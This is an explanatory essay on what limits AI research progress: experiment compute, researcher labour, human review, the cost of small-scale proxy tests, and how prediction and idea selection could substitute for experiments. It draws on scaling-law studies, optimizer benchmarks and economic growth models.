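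Most of the five thought the time needed to run experiments would be the main constraint. One said compute already limited experimentation because there was a backlog of tasks to run. This nearly answers the doubling question, since more chips would clear the backlog sooner, while more researchers would add to it.

But the researchers' answers depended on the kind of work. They said that coding time usually limits small experiments, so faster coding would allow many more of them. One also thought that talent limits fine-tuning (further training a finished model for a particular purpose) more than compute does. A laboratory can therefore be short of people for small experiments even when chips limit its large ones.

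The interviewees guessed that 900 times the labour would make AI progress between 2 and 20 times as fast, but stressed how uncertain they were. If experiments were a strict limit and labour couldn't make them more useful, the pace wouldn't change. The computer vision formula gives an increase of about 7 times for 900 times the human capital, which is within the interviewees' range. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the formula comes from data with no increase in labour close to 900-fold.

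*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations, held in August and September 2025. Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews and data in five. Ten interviews covered the trade-off between using scarce compute for research and for serving customers.

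One researcher at a leading AI company instead described human time as "a very key constraint on progress". The researcher expected this constraint to disappear once AI systems could judge their own answers well enough to improve without people. Two other participants said that AI systems could easily generate many ideas, and that the hard part was telling the good ones from the bad. Their view is very close to Weitzman's argument, although judging an idea may require an experiment, a knowledgeable person or both.

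These counts are weak evidence about what limits laboratories now. Field and colleagues asked about the path to automated research, and a researcher who mentions compute doesn't necessarily think it matters more than anything else. Only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part. The interviews show that many researchers regard compute as a serious limit, but not how much progress another chip or researcher would add.

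### Laboratories with fewer chips

US export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese laboratories might show what happens when compute is scarce. Z.ai spent $216 million on research and development compute in the year to June 2025, and MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025. OpenAI spent $5 billion in 2024, 23 times as much as Z.ai and 35 times as much as MiniMax.

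A May 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the best open models, which anyone can download, only four months behind the best closed ones. Chinese companies make many of the leading open models. If progress depended mainly on a laboratory's own experiments, companies with such small budgets should have fallen far behind.

This doesn't show that experiment compute is unimportant, because companies that are behind can use the results of other companies' experiments. Denain and Wu point out that these companies can read publications, hear rumours, study a competitor's model or train on its answers. Anthropic says that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. In Weitzman's terms, such a company adds to its stock of proven ideas, A, without running all the tests itself. The leading company has nobody to copy, so compute could limit it even if followers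 manage with much less.

Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should therefore need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax's share was more than twice OpenAI's, but Z.ai's was only slightly higher than OpenAI's. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on its video models. Excluding their final runs lowers it from 22.6% to about 12%, but that is too low because the total still includes the compute used to develop those models. With only three companies and such uncertain estimates, the comparison can't establish whether followers generally spend a larger share on final runs.

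Chinese buyers appear to want more chips than they can get legally. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. But the trade figures don't show whether buyers wanted the chips for experiments, final training runs or serving customers. The small budgets of Z.ai and MiniMax may be due as much to a lack of money as to a lack of chips.

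### When people can't check the work fast enough

The best evidence on human review comes from ordinary software companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that have been accepted, normally after review by colleagues.

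Output per developer and the number of pull requests each reviewer handled both nearly doubled by April 2026. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more changes than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The company did not have to undo or repair accepted changes more often than before.

Human review was therefore under pressure, but output still doubled. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites similar figures from Faros AI, a company that analyses software development. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, although review took 91% longer and bugs rose by 9%. Some companies remove people from code review altogether. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software company StrongDM, whose instructions to its AI agents forbid human code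 review.

AI laboratories may find human review harder to give up than the software company did. A faulty software change often causes a visible failure, while a faulty experiment can produce a believable number that leads a laboratory to adopt a useless method. If AI systems learn to catch such errors, a laboratory could replace much of its human review within months, as the software company did. It would still have to order chips a year or more in advance, so automating review could leave it short of compute instead of reviewers.

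## What it costs to test an idea, and what small experiments miss

The number of ideas a laboratory can test with its chips depends on how large each test has to be. The only certain test of a training method is a frontier run, which means training at the scale of the largest current models. Nobody can afford one for every idea, so researchers start with a small-scale proxy, a much cheaper run that they use to predict whether a method will help at full scale. They move to larger runs only while the results stay good.

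### From a small run to a frontier run

Some experiments use very little compute. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and their final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an Nvidia chip from 2017. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, a run takes less than two minutes.

Small runs are also noisy. The starting values and the order of the data are random, so training the same method twice gives slightly different losses. Even differences that matter are small, because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in compute. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute, lowering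 it by 1% takes about 1/0.05 = 20% more compute. A method that saves a useful 10% of compute would therefore lower the loss by only half a percent.

Researchers can average out the noise by repeating runs. If single runs of each method have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two averages of n runs each has a standard error of s × √(2/n). For an improvement of size s to be twice that error, each method needs 8 runs, or 16 in total. An improvement half that size needs 64 in total. About 23 of every 1,000 useless changes would still pass this test by luck, which matters a lot when most candidates are useless.

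The next step is to train the method at several sizes and fit a scaling law, a formula for how loss falls with compute. Gundlach and colleagues used

L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

where 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can get below on their text. They found A = 86.2 and α = 0.093 for the modern Transformer, and A = 39.7 and α = 0.067 for the LSTM. If we set the two losses equal and solve for the ratio of compute, the Transformer's advantage grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28. So each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles it. A series of sizes costs little more than its largest run. Three runs, each ten times as large as the one before, cost 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 1.11 times as much as the largest alone.

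The weak point is extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the compute of 2023 models, which is tens of thousands of times more than their largest runs used. They estimated a total gain of 3,360 times from all the changes they considered. When they varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curves fixed to a measured point, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860 times.

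Researchers have traced an error in a well-known scaling law partly to the small models it was based on. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a formula for dividing extra compute between a larger model and more data. A developer who followed it with ten times the compute would use 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the two formulas are about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan's team tested, but at 2023 scale the older one needs 3.7 times as much compute as the newer one. They don't know how many developers followed the older formula.

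A method that works well on its own must then work in combination with the other changes planned for the next model. The frontier run comes last and tests all the changes at once.

### A three-stage funnel

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 seed ideas, of which 2% are good. It tests each one at 1/1000 of frontier compute, those that pass at 1/100, and those that pass again at 1/10. Each stage passes 80% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones. These rates are invented for the example.

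| Scale of each test | Ideas tested | Compute used, in frontier runs | Good ideas left | Bad ideas left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 16 | 98 |
| 1/100 | 114 | 1.1 | 12.8 | 9.8 |
| 1/10 | 22.6 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 1.0 |

The three stages together use about 4.4 frontier runs' worth of compute and keep about 10 of the 20 good ideas, plus one bad one. Testing every idea at full size would take 1,000 frontier runs. In the fixed-cost formula, the compute per discovery is c/h, where c is the compute per idea tested and h is the hit rate. The funnel cuts c from 1 frontier run to 0.0044 and h from 2% to 1%, so a discovery takes 0.43 frontier runs instead of 50. Whitfill and Wu allow for this kind of saving in one version of their model, where compute falls by a factor of 1,000 if runs at 1/1000 of frontier compute predict accurately.

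For comparison, OpenAI's experiments in 2024 cost roughly four to nine times as much as its final training runs. If we count those final runs together as one frontier run, the company could have paid for one or two such funnels that year. That assumes one run per test. With five, to tune settings and average out noise, the funnel would cost as much as 22 frontier runs.

Losing half the good ideas is partly a choice. A more lenient first stage that passed 95% of the good ideas and 30% of the bad ones would raise the total compute to 8.6 frontier runs and save about two more good ideas. Each extra discovery would take 2.2 frontier runs, five times the average in the original funnel but still far below 50. A laboratory should relax its early tests if it has spare chips, and otherwise has to accept losing good ideas.

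All of this assumes that mistakes at one stage are independent of mistakes at the next, so a bad idea that passes the first stage by luck will probably fail a later one. But if a method helps small models and not large ones, repeating the test on slightly larger models is less likely to reveal the problem.

### Stopping early and copying settings

Laboratories have two older ways to make tests cheaper, and both are useful only with some care.

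Successive halving saves compute by stopping weak candidates early. In its simplest form, a researcher trains every candidate briefly, drops the worse half, doubles the training of the rest and repeats until one is left. If there are 64 candidates and a full run of each takes 64 units of compute, training them all fully uses 4,096 units. Successive halving uses 64 units for the first round and 32 for each of the next six, or 256 in total. Jamieson and Talwalkar applied the method in 2016 to choosing hyperparameters, the settings that researchers fix before training, such as the learning rate. *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) still lists their paper among the main work on speeding up hyperparameter search.

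The method depends on early results predicting final ones, which they often don't. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, and ten alternatives. The optimizers' loss curves could cross several times as the learning rate fell towards the end of training, so the leader halfway through did not always win. They recommend comparing only finished runs. A researcher can still give each candidate a short but complete run, with its own falling learning rate, but then has to restart the remaining candidates from scratch in each round. This raises the compute in the example from 256 units to 7 × 64 = 448, still about a ninth of 4,096.

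Wen and colleagues instead narrowed their search as models got larger. They first tuned every setting of every optimizer, one at a time, on models of up to about 500 million parameters. AdamW alone had eight settings. With five values for each, a full grid would have 390,625 combinations, while one pass through the settings needs about 32 new runs. They then retuned only the settings whose best values changed with scale, and tested only a few optimizers at 1.2 billion parameters.

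Copying settings from small models to large ones avoids most of the expensive tuning, but it doesn't work well with the usual way of setting up a network. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) found in *Tensor Programs V* that the best learning rate for a simple image network changed about tenfold as they widened its layers from 256 to 8,192 units. A unit in a wider layer adds up more inputs. If training changes each of its n parameters by an amount η, and all the changes push its output the same way, the output moves by about n × η. A layer ten times as wide therefore needs a tenth of the learning rate to keep its output from moving too far.

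Their method, μTransfer, builds such corrections into the network, with different rules for different layers. Researchers then tune a small version and copy its settings to the large one without further tuning. Yang and colleagues tuned a 40-million-parameter model and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion parameters. The larger model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the large training run. Some settings did not carry over, including weight decay, which keeps parameters from growing too large.

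Developers now use μTransfer's rules, known as μP, but Wen and colleagues also describe a simpler approach as common practice. Developers find the best settings at several small sizes, fit a curve and read off the value for the large model. When Wen and colleagues checked their own curve with a full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best. Qiu and colleagues have since worked out how weight decay should change with size and adapted μP to newer optimizers. They found that the best learning rate for some of these optimizers still drifts with width, although further corrections mostly fix this. They advise caution when the large model is more than ten times as wide as the small one.

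### Gains that shrink with scale

Papers regularly report optimizers that train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Many of these gains come from a badly tuned baseline. Wen and colleagues made AdamW up to twice as fast in one widely copied recipe by changing only the learning rate. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no optimizer they tested was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the speedup from the best ones fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Extrapolating this trend, they predicted that Muon, one of the leading alternatives, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

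Qiu and colleagues repeated the comparison with similar models and got a different result. Muon and two related optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, as long as the researchers adjusted learning rate and weight decay correctly for model size. Without those adjustments, the advantage quickly disappeared. On this account, the optimizers work just as well in larger models if researchers don't simply copy the settings from smaller ones.

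*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov et al., 2025) ranked the optimizers differently again. AdEMAMix and MARS did far better than the rest on models with 720 million parameters. Plain Muon got worse as models grew, but a variant called D-Muon did not. The paper also found that common default settings can change the ranking.

Qiu's explanation seems more convincing for Muon. At 1.2 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues ran a full search to check their predicted settings only for AdamW, so slightly wrong settings for Muon could have hidden part of its advantage. On their larger models, Qiu and colleagues doubled and halved each optimizer's learning rate and weight decay, and none of these changes improved the results. Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, was also trained with a version of Muon, but one successful run doesn't show how fast AdamW would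 have been. All three comparisons are also far below frontier scale. Wen's largest run took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 1/7,000 of the low estimate for GPT-4o.

The funnel is much less efficient when some ideas' gains shrink as models grow. Suppose 100 of the 980 bad ideas help small models. They pass the first two stages as easily as good ideas do, and behave like ordinary bad ideas only at 1/10 scale. Total compute rises from 4.4 to 11.4 frontier runs, because 64 of them reach the compute-heavy last stage. About 6 of those pass it, and the final list then has 17 or 18 ideas, only 10 of them good.

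### Gains that appear only at scale

The opposite mistake is harder to notice, because a laboratory rarely finds out how an idea it rejected would have performed with more compute. Developers normally filter web text before training on it, for example. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared unfiltered text with five filtered versions, using a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute but the best results with the most compute.

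Tests on the smallest model would have missed this. At 15 million parameters, models trained on unfiltered text showed no sign of overtaking those trained on text from four of the five filters, however long training continued. At 330 million parameters and above, they overtook the models for all five filters after enough training. The researchers also trained models on pages whose words they had shuffled into random order. This made the smallest model worse, but larger models still learned from the pages, probably because related words still appeared together.

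The filters are still useful to today's developers. Mohri and colleagues were looking for the best result regardless of cost, and their larger models read the same small sample many times. They predict that for a collection of 240 trillion tokens, training without a filter could become the best choice from about 10³⁰ FLOP, at least 20,000 times the estimates of GPT-4o's training compute. The best filter starts to keep more text at much lower compute. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that the best filter for one collection kept the top 3% of the text at low compute, and predicts that at 10²³ FLOP it would keep the top 10%, or 30% for another collection. A gradual shift like this is not a serious problem, because developers can detect it by running experiments at a series of sizes and adjust the filter.

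Gundlach and colleagues argue that improvements of this kind account for most past progress. On a logarithmic scale, they attribute 88% of the total gain they could reconstruct up to 2023 to the move from LSTMs to Transformers and the corrected division between parameters and data. They treat mixture-of-experts networks, which send each token through only some of their parts, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies, one estimating a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. Their estimates are hard to reconcile, but in both studies the gain rises with compute.

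Most other changes behaved the same at every size that Gundlach and colleagues tried. Undoing four improvements made to the Transformer since 2017 changed its scaling exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089. The funnel should therefore work well for ordinary improvements, but it is less reliable for the few that matter most.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues looked for changing exponents in data on published models and found almost none. But the compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year, so it is hard to distinguish a gain that grows with compute from one that arrives with time. Experiments can separate the two, although those of Gundlach and colleagues used very small models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts Gundlach and colleagues' finding but suggests another explanation, that researchers may have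 found methods suited to large scale because they kept getting more compute. If so, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips might find different methods suited to its own scale, and past progress would be a poor guide to what it could achieve.

Whether small experiments catch such a method depends on whether it looks good, useless or harmful at small scale. The Transformer would have passed the funnel easily, since it already needed only about an eighth of the LSTM's compute at the easiest loss target. But suppose 5 of the 20 good ideas in the example look useless below 1/10 of frontier scale. Each idea then has only a 10% chance of passing each of the first two stages, so on average 5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04 of them survive. The laboratory almost always loses all five, which could be the most valuable of the 20.

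Nobody knows how common these ideas are, because we only hear about methods that somebody noticed. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a limit on compute could prevent laboratories from discovering improvements as well as using them. Forethought adds that larger experiments need less skill from the researcher. At today's scale, even a badly built Transformer would obviously beat an LSTM, so more compute per test can replace some of the judgement needed to interpret an ambiguous result from a small experiment.

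### Changes that overlap

A method can pass every test when tried alone and still add little to the final model. The changes that Gundlach and colleagues combined gave a 7.9-fold gain instead of the predicted 21.7-fold, which is about two thirds of the expected gain on a logarithmic scale. If ten approved methods each improved efficiency by 5%, multiplying their gains would give a 63% improvement. If they overlapped in the same proportion as those changes, the improvement would be 39%.

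The funnel in the example ends with about 11 methods. Ablating each one takes 12 runs, one with the full bundle and 11 that each leave out one method. At 1/10 of frontier scale, these runs use as much compute as 1.2 frontier runs, about a quarter of what the funnel used. Testing every pair would take 55 runs, or the compute of 5.5 frontier runs, which is more than the funnel used. Laboratories are therefore likely to check their final bundle but leave most interactions between its methods untested.

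A new method can interact with the training plan as well as with other new methods. In the tests by Wen and colleagues, Muon was the best optimizer for models trained on up to four times the standard amount of data for their size, but two others did better at eight times that amount. A developer who later decides to train a smaller model for longer may therefore have to repeat comparisons that seemed settled.

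### Abilities that small models lack

Scaling laws work because loss on ordinary text changes smoothly with model size, unlike other results. For example, reinforcement learning makes a model's successful attempts more likely, so a model that never solves a problem learns nothing from that problem.

A large model might solve a problem in 5% of attempts and a small one in 0.01%. With 64 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or 96%, for the large model and 0.6% for the small one. A better training method could help the large model a lot but look worthless on the small one, which would rarely have a success to learn from. Easier problems would give the small model more successes, but a method that works for simple sums may not help with long proofs.

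Forethought cites several studies in which reinforcement learning on small models plateaued at much lower performance than on larger models trained for longer. It considers this evidence suggestive but not conclusive, and knows of no study that measures the gain at each level of compute, as Gundlach and colleagues did for ordinary training. A clean comparison would be hard to set up because reinforcement learning follows long earlier stages of training that also change with scale.

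### What is cheap to check

For some research, experimenting on the full-size model takes little compute. A researcher who wants a finished model to answer faster can test a new method directly on that model. Producing a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, so a thousand answers of a thousand tokens each from a 100-billion-parameter model take 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, one fifty-millionth of the low estimate for training GPT-4o. Researchers can therefore skip the small-scale proxy and take ideas of this kind almost straight to the final test.

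The cost of testing ideas for post-training, the work on a model after its main training on text, is in between. Researchers can start each test from the same pretrained model and pay only for the later stage. Wen and colleagues put pretraining at more than 95% of the training cost of DeepSeek-V3, so a laboratory could have repeated its whole post-training about 20 times for the price of one full run. DeepSeek released V3 at the end of 2024, before reinforcement learning became a major part of training, so the saving is probably smaller now. Short trials of a new reward or a different set of examples still cost much less than a full run.

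Pretraining ideas take the most compute to test. A new architecture, optimizer or data mixture changes the model from its first training step, so every test has to start from nearly random parameters. If the change is meant to make later reinforcement learning more effective, a proper test has to include both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Experiment compute is therefore most likely to be the binding constraint in pretraining research, and least likely in work on inference.

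### Time that extra chips can't save

Tests also take time, and adding chips can only partly shorten them. Each training step starts from the parameters that the previous one produced, so the steps can't run at the same time. Extra chips can process a larger batch of text in each step, which gives a better direction for the next change to the parameters. Beyond a certain batch size, though, more text improves that direction very little.

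By a common approximation, the number of training steps is proportional to 1 + b/B, where B is the batch size and b is a constant for the training task. If a run at B = b instead uses four times as many chips to process a batch four times as large in the same time, the number of steps falls from 2 units to 1.25. The run then takes 37.5% less time but uses 2.5 times as much compute. Even with unlimited chips, increasing the batch size could only halve the original time.

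Running a test faster may also change its result. Wen and colleagues used chips equivalent to about 12 H100s and needed batches of more than 400,000 tokens to use them fully. In the most carefully tuned experiments by Semenov and colleagues, batches had at most 100,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues think this difference in batch size is a large part of why the two teams disagree about Muon, which does better with large batches.

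Small models are quicker to train, so the early stages of a funnel take less time than the later ones. If parameters and data both grow with the square root of compute, a test at 1/1000 of frontier scale uses about 1/32 of the data. With the same batch size and the same time per step, that test takes 3 days if the frontier run takes 100. The tests at 1/100 and 1/10 take 10 and 32 days, so an idea needs about 45 days to get through all three stages before the frontier run begins.

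With ten times as many chips, the laboratory could send 10,000 ideas through the funnel at once instead of 1,000, but each would still take 45 days. This delay matters most when ideas build on each other, as in Weitzman's model, where proven ideas are combined to make new ones. A laboratory that waits for proof could get through only about eight generations of ideas a year. Using four times as many chips on every run would raise that to about 13. The laboratory could also go faster by building on methods that have passed only the 3-day test, at the risk of building on some that don't work at full scale.

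## Choosing what to test: how far prediction can replace experiments

A laboratory that can't run more tests can still try to choose better ideas to test. Weitzman's model omits this choice because every seed idea in it has the same chance of success. Real ideas differ in how likely they are to work and how much they help. Jones built a growth model around differences in quality, and steady growth in that model depends on researchers being able to sort ideas using almost no resources.

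### When only the best combination counts

Jones calls each combination a recipe and gives it a productivity drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The economy uses only the best recipe it has found for each purpose, so a new recipe is useful only if it is more productive than the current best.

The chance of beating the record falls as researchers try more recipes. If they have tried 99 and try one more, each of the 100 is equally likely to be the best, so the new one has a 1 in 100 chance of setting a record. After 9,999 recipes, the chance is 1 in 10,000. Jones proves a more general version for practically any distribution of productivity. Let K be the number of recipes tried, Z the current record and F̄(Z) the chance that a random recipe beats it. As K grows, K × F̄(Z) converges to a distribution with a mean of 1, so F̄(Z) is roughly 1/K.

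How far the record rises does depend on the distribution. The next table uses a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Current record | Average number of recipes needed to beat it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 44 |
| 3 | 741 |
| 4 | 31,574 |
| 5 | 3.5 million |
| 6 | 1 billion |

The next success becomes about three times as hard to find when the record rises from 0 to 1, and almost 300 times as hard when it rises from 5 to 6.

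With Weitzman's constant hit rate, discoveries grow in proportion to tests. If 1% of tests succeed, 10,000 tests give 100 discoveries and a million give 10,000. But if only records count, meaning results that beat all earlier ones, the first 10,000 tests produce about 10 on average and the first million about 14.

Machine learning has some of both. A model can use dozens of improvements at once, so for those it makes sense to count successes. But it normally has one optimizer and one method of encoding word order, and for each of these only the best option matters. If a laboratory picks optimizers at random and has already tried a thousand, the next one has about a one in a thousand chance of being the best so far.

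### Steady growth from an enormous search

Jones still gets steady growth, because in his model the number of recipes that researchers evaluate explodes as well. With N ingredients, each of which can be in or out, there are 2^N recipes. The simplest case is an exponential distribution, where F̄(x) = e^(−θx) and θ sets how quickly good recipes become rare. The record is then roughly where 2^N × e^(−θZ) = 1, which gives

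Z = N × ln 2 / θ

The record rises in proportion to the number of ingredients, N. If N grows by 2% a year because the number of researchers is growing, productivity also grows by 2% a year. With a normal distribution, the record rises with the square root of N, so productivity grows at half the rate of N.

The calculation leaves out the resources needed to evaluate all these recipes. A 21st ingredient adds about a million recipes, and a 31st adds more than a billion. In the simplest version of the model, each researcher handles the same number of new ingredients every year, so the number of recipes each researcher has to evaluate doubles with every ingredient added.

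If every evaluation uses real resources, such as compute, growth slows instead. Suppose a laboratory's total number of completed tests doubles every year, which is about a thousandfold per decade. If test results follow a standard normal distribution, the laboratory's record is typically around 3.1 after a thousand tests, 4.8 after a million, 6.0 after a billion and 7.0 after a trillion. The record rises by 54%, 26% and 17% in the three successive decades, even though the number of tests grows at the same rate throughout.

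Algorithmic efficiency is a multiplier, so it may be more natural to assume that its logarithm follows the bell curve. If one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of 2.7, the same three decades multiply efficiency by 5.3, 3.5 and 2.8. Progress is much faster than if efficiency itself followed the bell curve, but it still slows.

When tests take a lot of resources, steady growth requires a distribution in which extreme successes are far more common. An earlier model by the economist Sam Kortum used a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of finding a recipe better than x is x^(−β). With β = 3, running a thousand times as many tests always multiplies the record by 10. Jones thinks the evidence fits his own assumption better, because Kortum's model implies a constant number of patents a year. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, but 186,000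 in 2019. Jones acknowledges that changes in patent law may explain part of the rise. Patent counts are also weak evidence about training methods. Without knowing the shape of the distribution, we can't tell whether a laboratory with exponentially growing experiment compute should expect its progress to slow.

### Sorting without testing

Jones asks whether researchers could evaluate so many recipes. His main answer is that they can discard the bad ones immediately. He recalls that the economist George Akerlof asked him whether most combinations aren't like chicken ice cream. Chess grandmasters similarly find strong moves without examining every line of play.

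He also calculates that the number of recipes worth serious attention grows slowly. Doubling the number of recipes produces ln 2, or about 0.7, new records on average, whether the starting number is a thousand or a million. Since each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes, a researcher who could go straight to the promising ones would have about the same amount of work each time.

Somebody still has to find those recipes among the rest. If a person needed one second to dismiss each one, the recipes added by the 21st ingredient would take 12 days without sleep, and those added by the 31st would take 34 years. AI systems can do this with relatively little compute. A language model with 8 billion parameters that reads and writes 2,000 tokens about each proposal needs about 3.2 × 10¹³ FLOP per proposal. A billion proposals would take 3.2 × 10²² FLOP, as much as three tests at 1/1000 of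 the low estimate for GPT-4o. A laboratory could therefore have an AI system judge a billion ideas, and the difficulty is whether its judgments would be accurate.

Jones assumes that each recipe's productivity is independent of all the others, even those that share almost every ingredient. If methods behaved like that, we could learn nothing about an untested one from past experiments. Jones leaves recipes with correlated results to future research. In machine learning, the results of related methods are clearly correlated. For example, the changes Gundlach and colleagues combined overlapped, but together they still produced a large improvement, as the separate tests had suggested. Prediction relies on such correlations and will work only where they hold.

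### AI as a guide to the combinations

*Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2018) presents a growth model centred on prediction. Researchers combine the knowledge they have access to, and AI helps them predict which combinations have the most potential. AI can also help them find useful knowledge they didn't know about. Separate parameters set how much knowledge one researcher can access, how much harder discoveries get as the easy ones run out or combinations become more complex, and how easily researchers form teams.

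A larger set of combinations helps at first, but researchers become less able to search it as it grows. Jones points out that Agrawal and colleagues make the effect of additional combinations fall to zero because growth would otherwise explode. The result resembles Weitzman's limit, except that researchers run out of capacity to search rather than money for tests.

Agrawal and colleagues doubt that AI can remove this limit permanently, because the number of combinations eventually becomes too large for any system. Each new idea doubles the number of combinations, and 20 doublings multiply it by about a million. An AI system that could search a million times as many combinations as a person could therefore handle only 20 more ideas. With 266 ideas, there are about 10⁸⁰ combinations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

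This is a convincing argument against trying every combination, but a good search doesn't need to try them all. An AI system could build a promising method by testing one change at a time, as some teams already do, but it would also miss changes that help only when combined. How soon the search space outgrows AI's ability to search it therefore depends on how strongly methods interact.

The same economists, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, consider tests that cost money in a later paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*. They model researchers who test candidates in the order a predictive model ranks them. They describe the ranking by its hazard function, which gives the chance that the next test succeeds if all earlier ones have failed. If the top three candidates have independent chances of 40%, 20% and 10%, three tests give a 57% chance of at least one success. If each candidate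 has a 2% chance instead, the chance of at least one success is 6%.

*Superhuman Science*, by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, shows that better prediction can increase or reduce the demand for tests, depending on the type of innovation. If a test costs $1 million and an improvement is worth $30 million, nobody would run tests with a 2% chance of success, because each returns only $600,000 on average. If better prediction raises the chance to 20%, each test returns $6 million, and a company would want to test every good candidate it has. But a company that must find one improvement whatever the cost, and has no use for a second, would cut its average number of tests from 50 to 5. AI laboratories can use many improvements in the same model, so better prediction would probably make them want more experiment compute.

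### What good selection is worth

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 seed ideas, of which 2% are good, and can test only 20. If it picks at random, it finds 0.4 improvements on average. If its researchers can raise the hit rate to 20%, it finds 4, and with perfect foresight it finds 20. Because the hit rate can't exceed 100%, better selection can multiply discoveries by at most 1 divided by the hit rate of random choice, which here is 1/0.02 = 50. A laboratory that already had a hit rate of 25% could increase its discoveries at most fourfold.

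Near the ceiling, the supply of ideas can limit discovery again. The list has only 20 good ideas, so a laboratory with perfect foresight and enough chips for 100 tests would find only 20 improvements. It could find more only if the list had more good ideas.

A longer list of ideas can also help a laboratory that is far from the ceiling. In a hypothetical case, an AI system scores every idea, and the scores of good and bad ideas follow two bell curves of equal width. The further apart the curves are, the more often a good idea outscores a bad one. The laboratory tests the 20 highest-scoring ideas, and 2% of the ideas are good however long the list is.

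| How often a good idea outscores a bad one | Improvements from a list of 1,000 | Improvements from a list of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 64% | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 77% | 2.9 | 8.5 |
| 95% | 10.0 | 19.8 |
| 100% | 20 | 20 |

When the scores are useless, having a hundred times as many ideas makes no difference, as in Weitzman's model. At 77%, it almost triples the number of improvements with no extra tests. A laboratory short of compute could therefore still benefit from AI systems that propose ideas, if it also had a reasonable way to judge those ideas.

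The right-hand column is optimistic, though, because it depends on the far ends of the two bell curves, where real scores may not follow the curves. The top 20 out of 100,000 ideas could be mostly ones that the scoring system overrates, and a longer list would then only add more of them.

Selection also helps a laboratory less if it already has good small-scale tests. In the three-stage funnel, where randomly chosen ideas went through ever larger tests, a discovery took 0.43 frontier runs. If perfect prediction filled the funnel with 1,000 good ideas and no bad ones, the stages would use compute equal to 1 + 8 + 64 = 73 frontier runs and pass 512 ideas, or 0.14 frontier runs per discovery. That is a threefold improvement instead of a 50-fold one, because the small tests had already removed most of the bad ideas with very little compute. Most of the remaining compute goes to confirming good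 ideas at 1/10 of frontier scale. To save much more compute, the laboratory would have to trust its predictions enough to skip some of the larger tests.

### Predicting which method will win

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models or experts can pick the better of two methods without running them. (Jiaxin Wen, the lead author, is not the Wen of the optimizer comparison.) Each pair of methods, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules, came from a single AI conference paper, because results from different papers may differ for reasons unrelated to the methods. The models and experts had to predict which method had won on more of the paper's benchmarks, or standard tests.

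An AI system summarised each method without its results, and students checked the 1,585 pairs used for the test. The study mainly used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose training data ended in June 2024, and at least one method in each test pair was published after that. GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, even when it could look up older papers. After fine-tuning on 6,000 earlier pairs, it scored 77%. When it was fine-tuned to write out its reasoning before answering, it scored only 48%, probably because it learned from its own reasoning, which was often poor.

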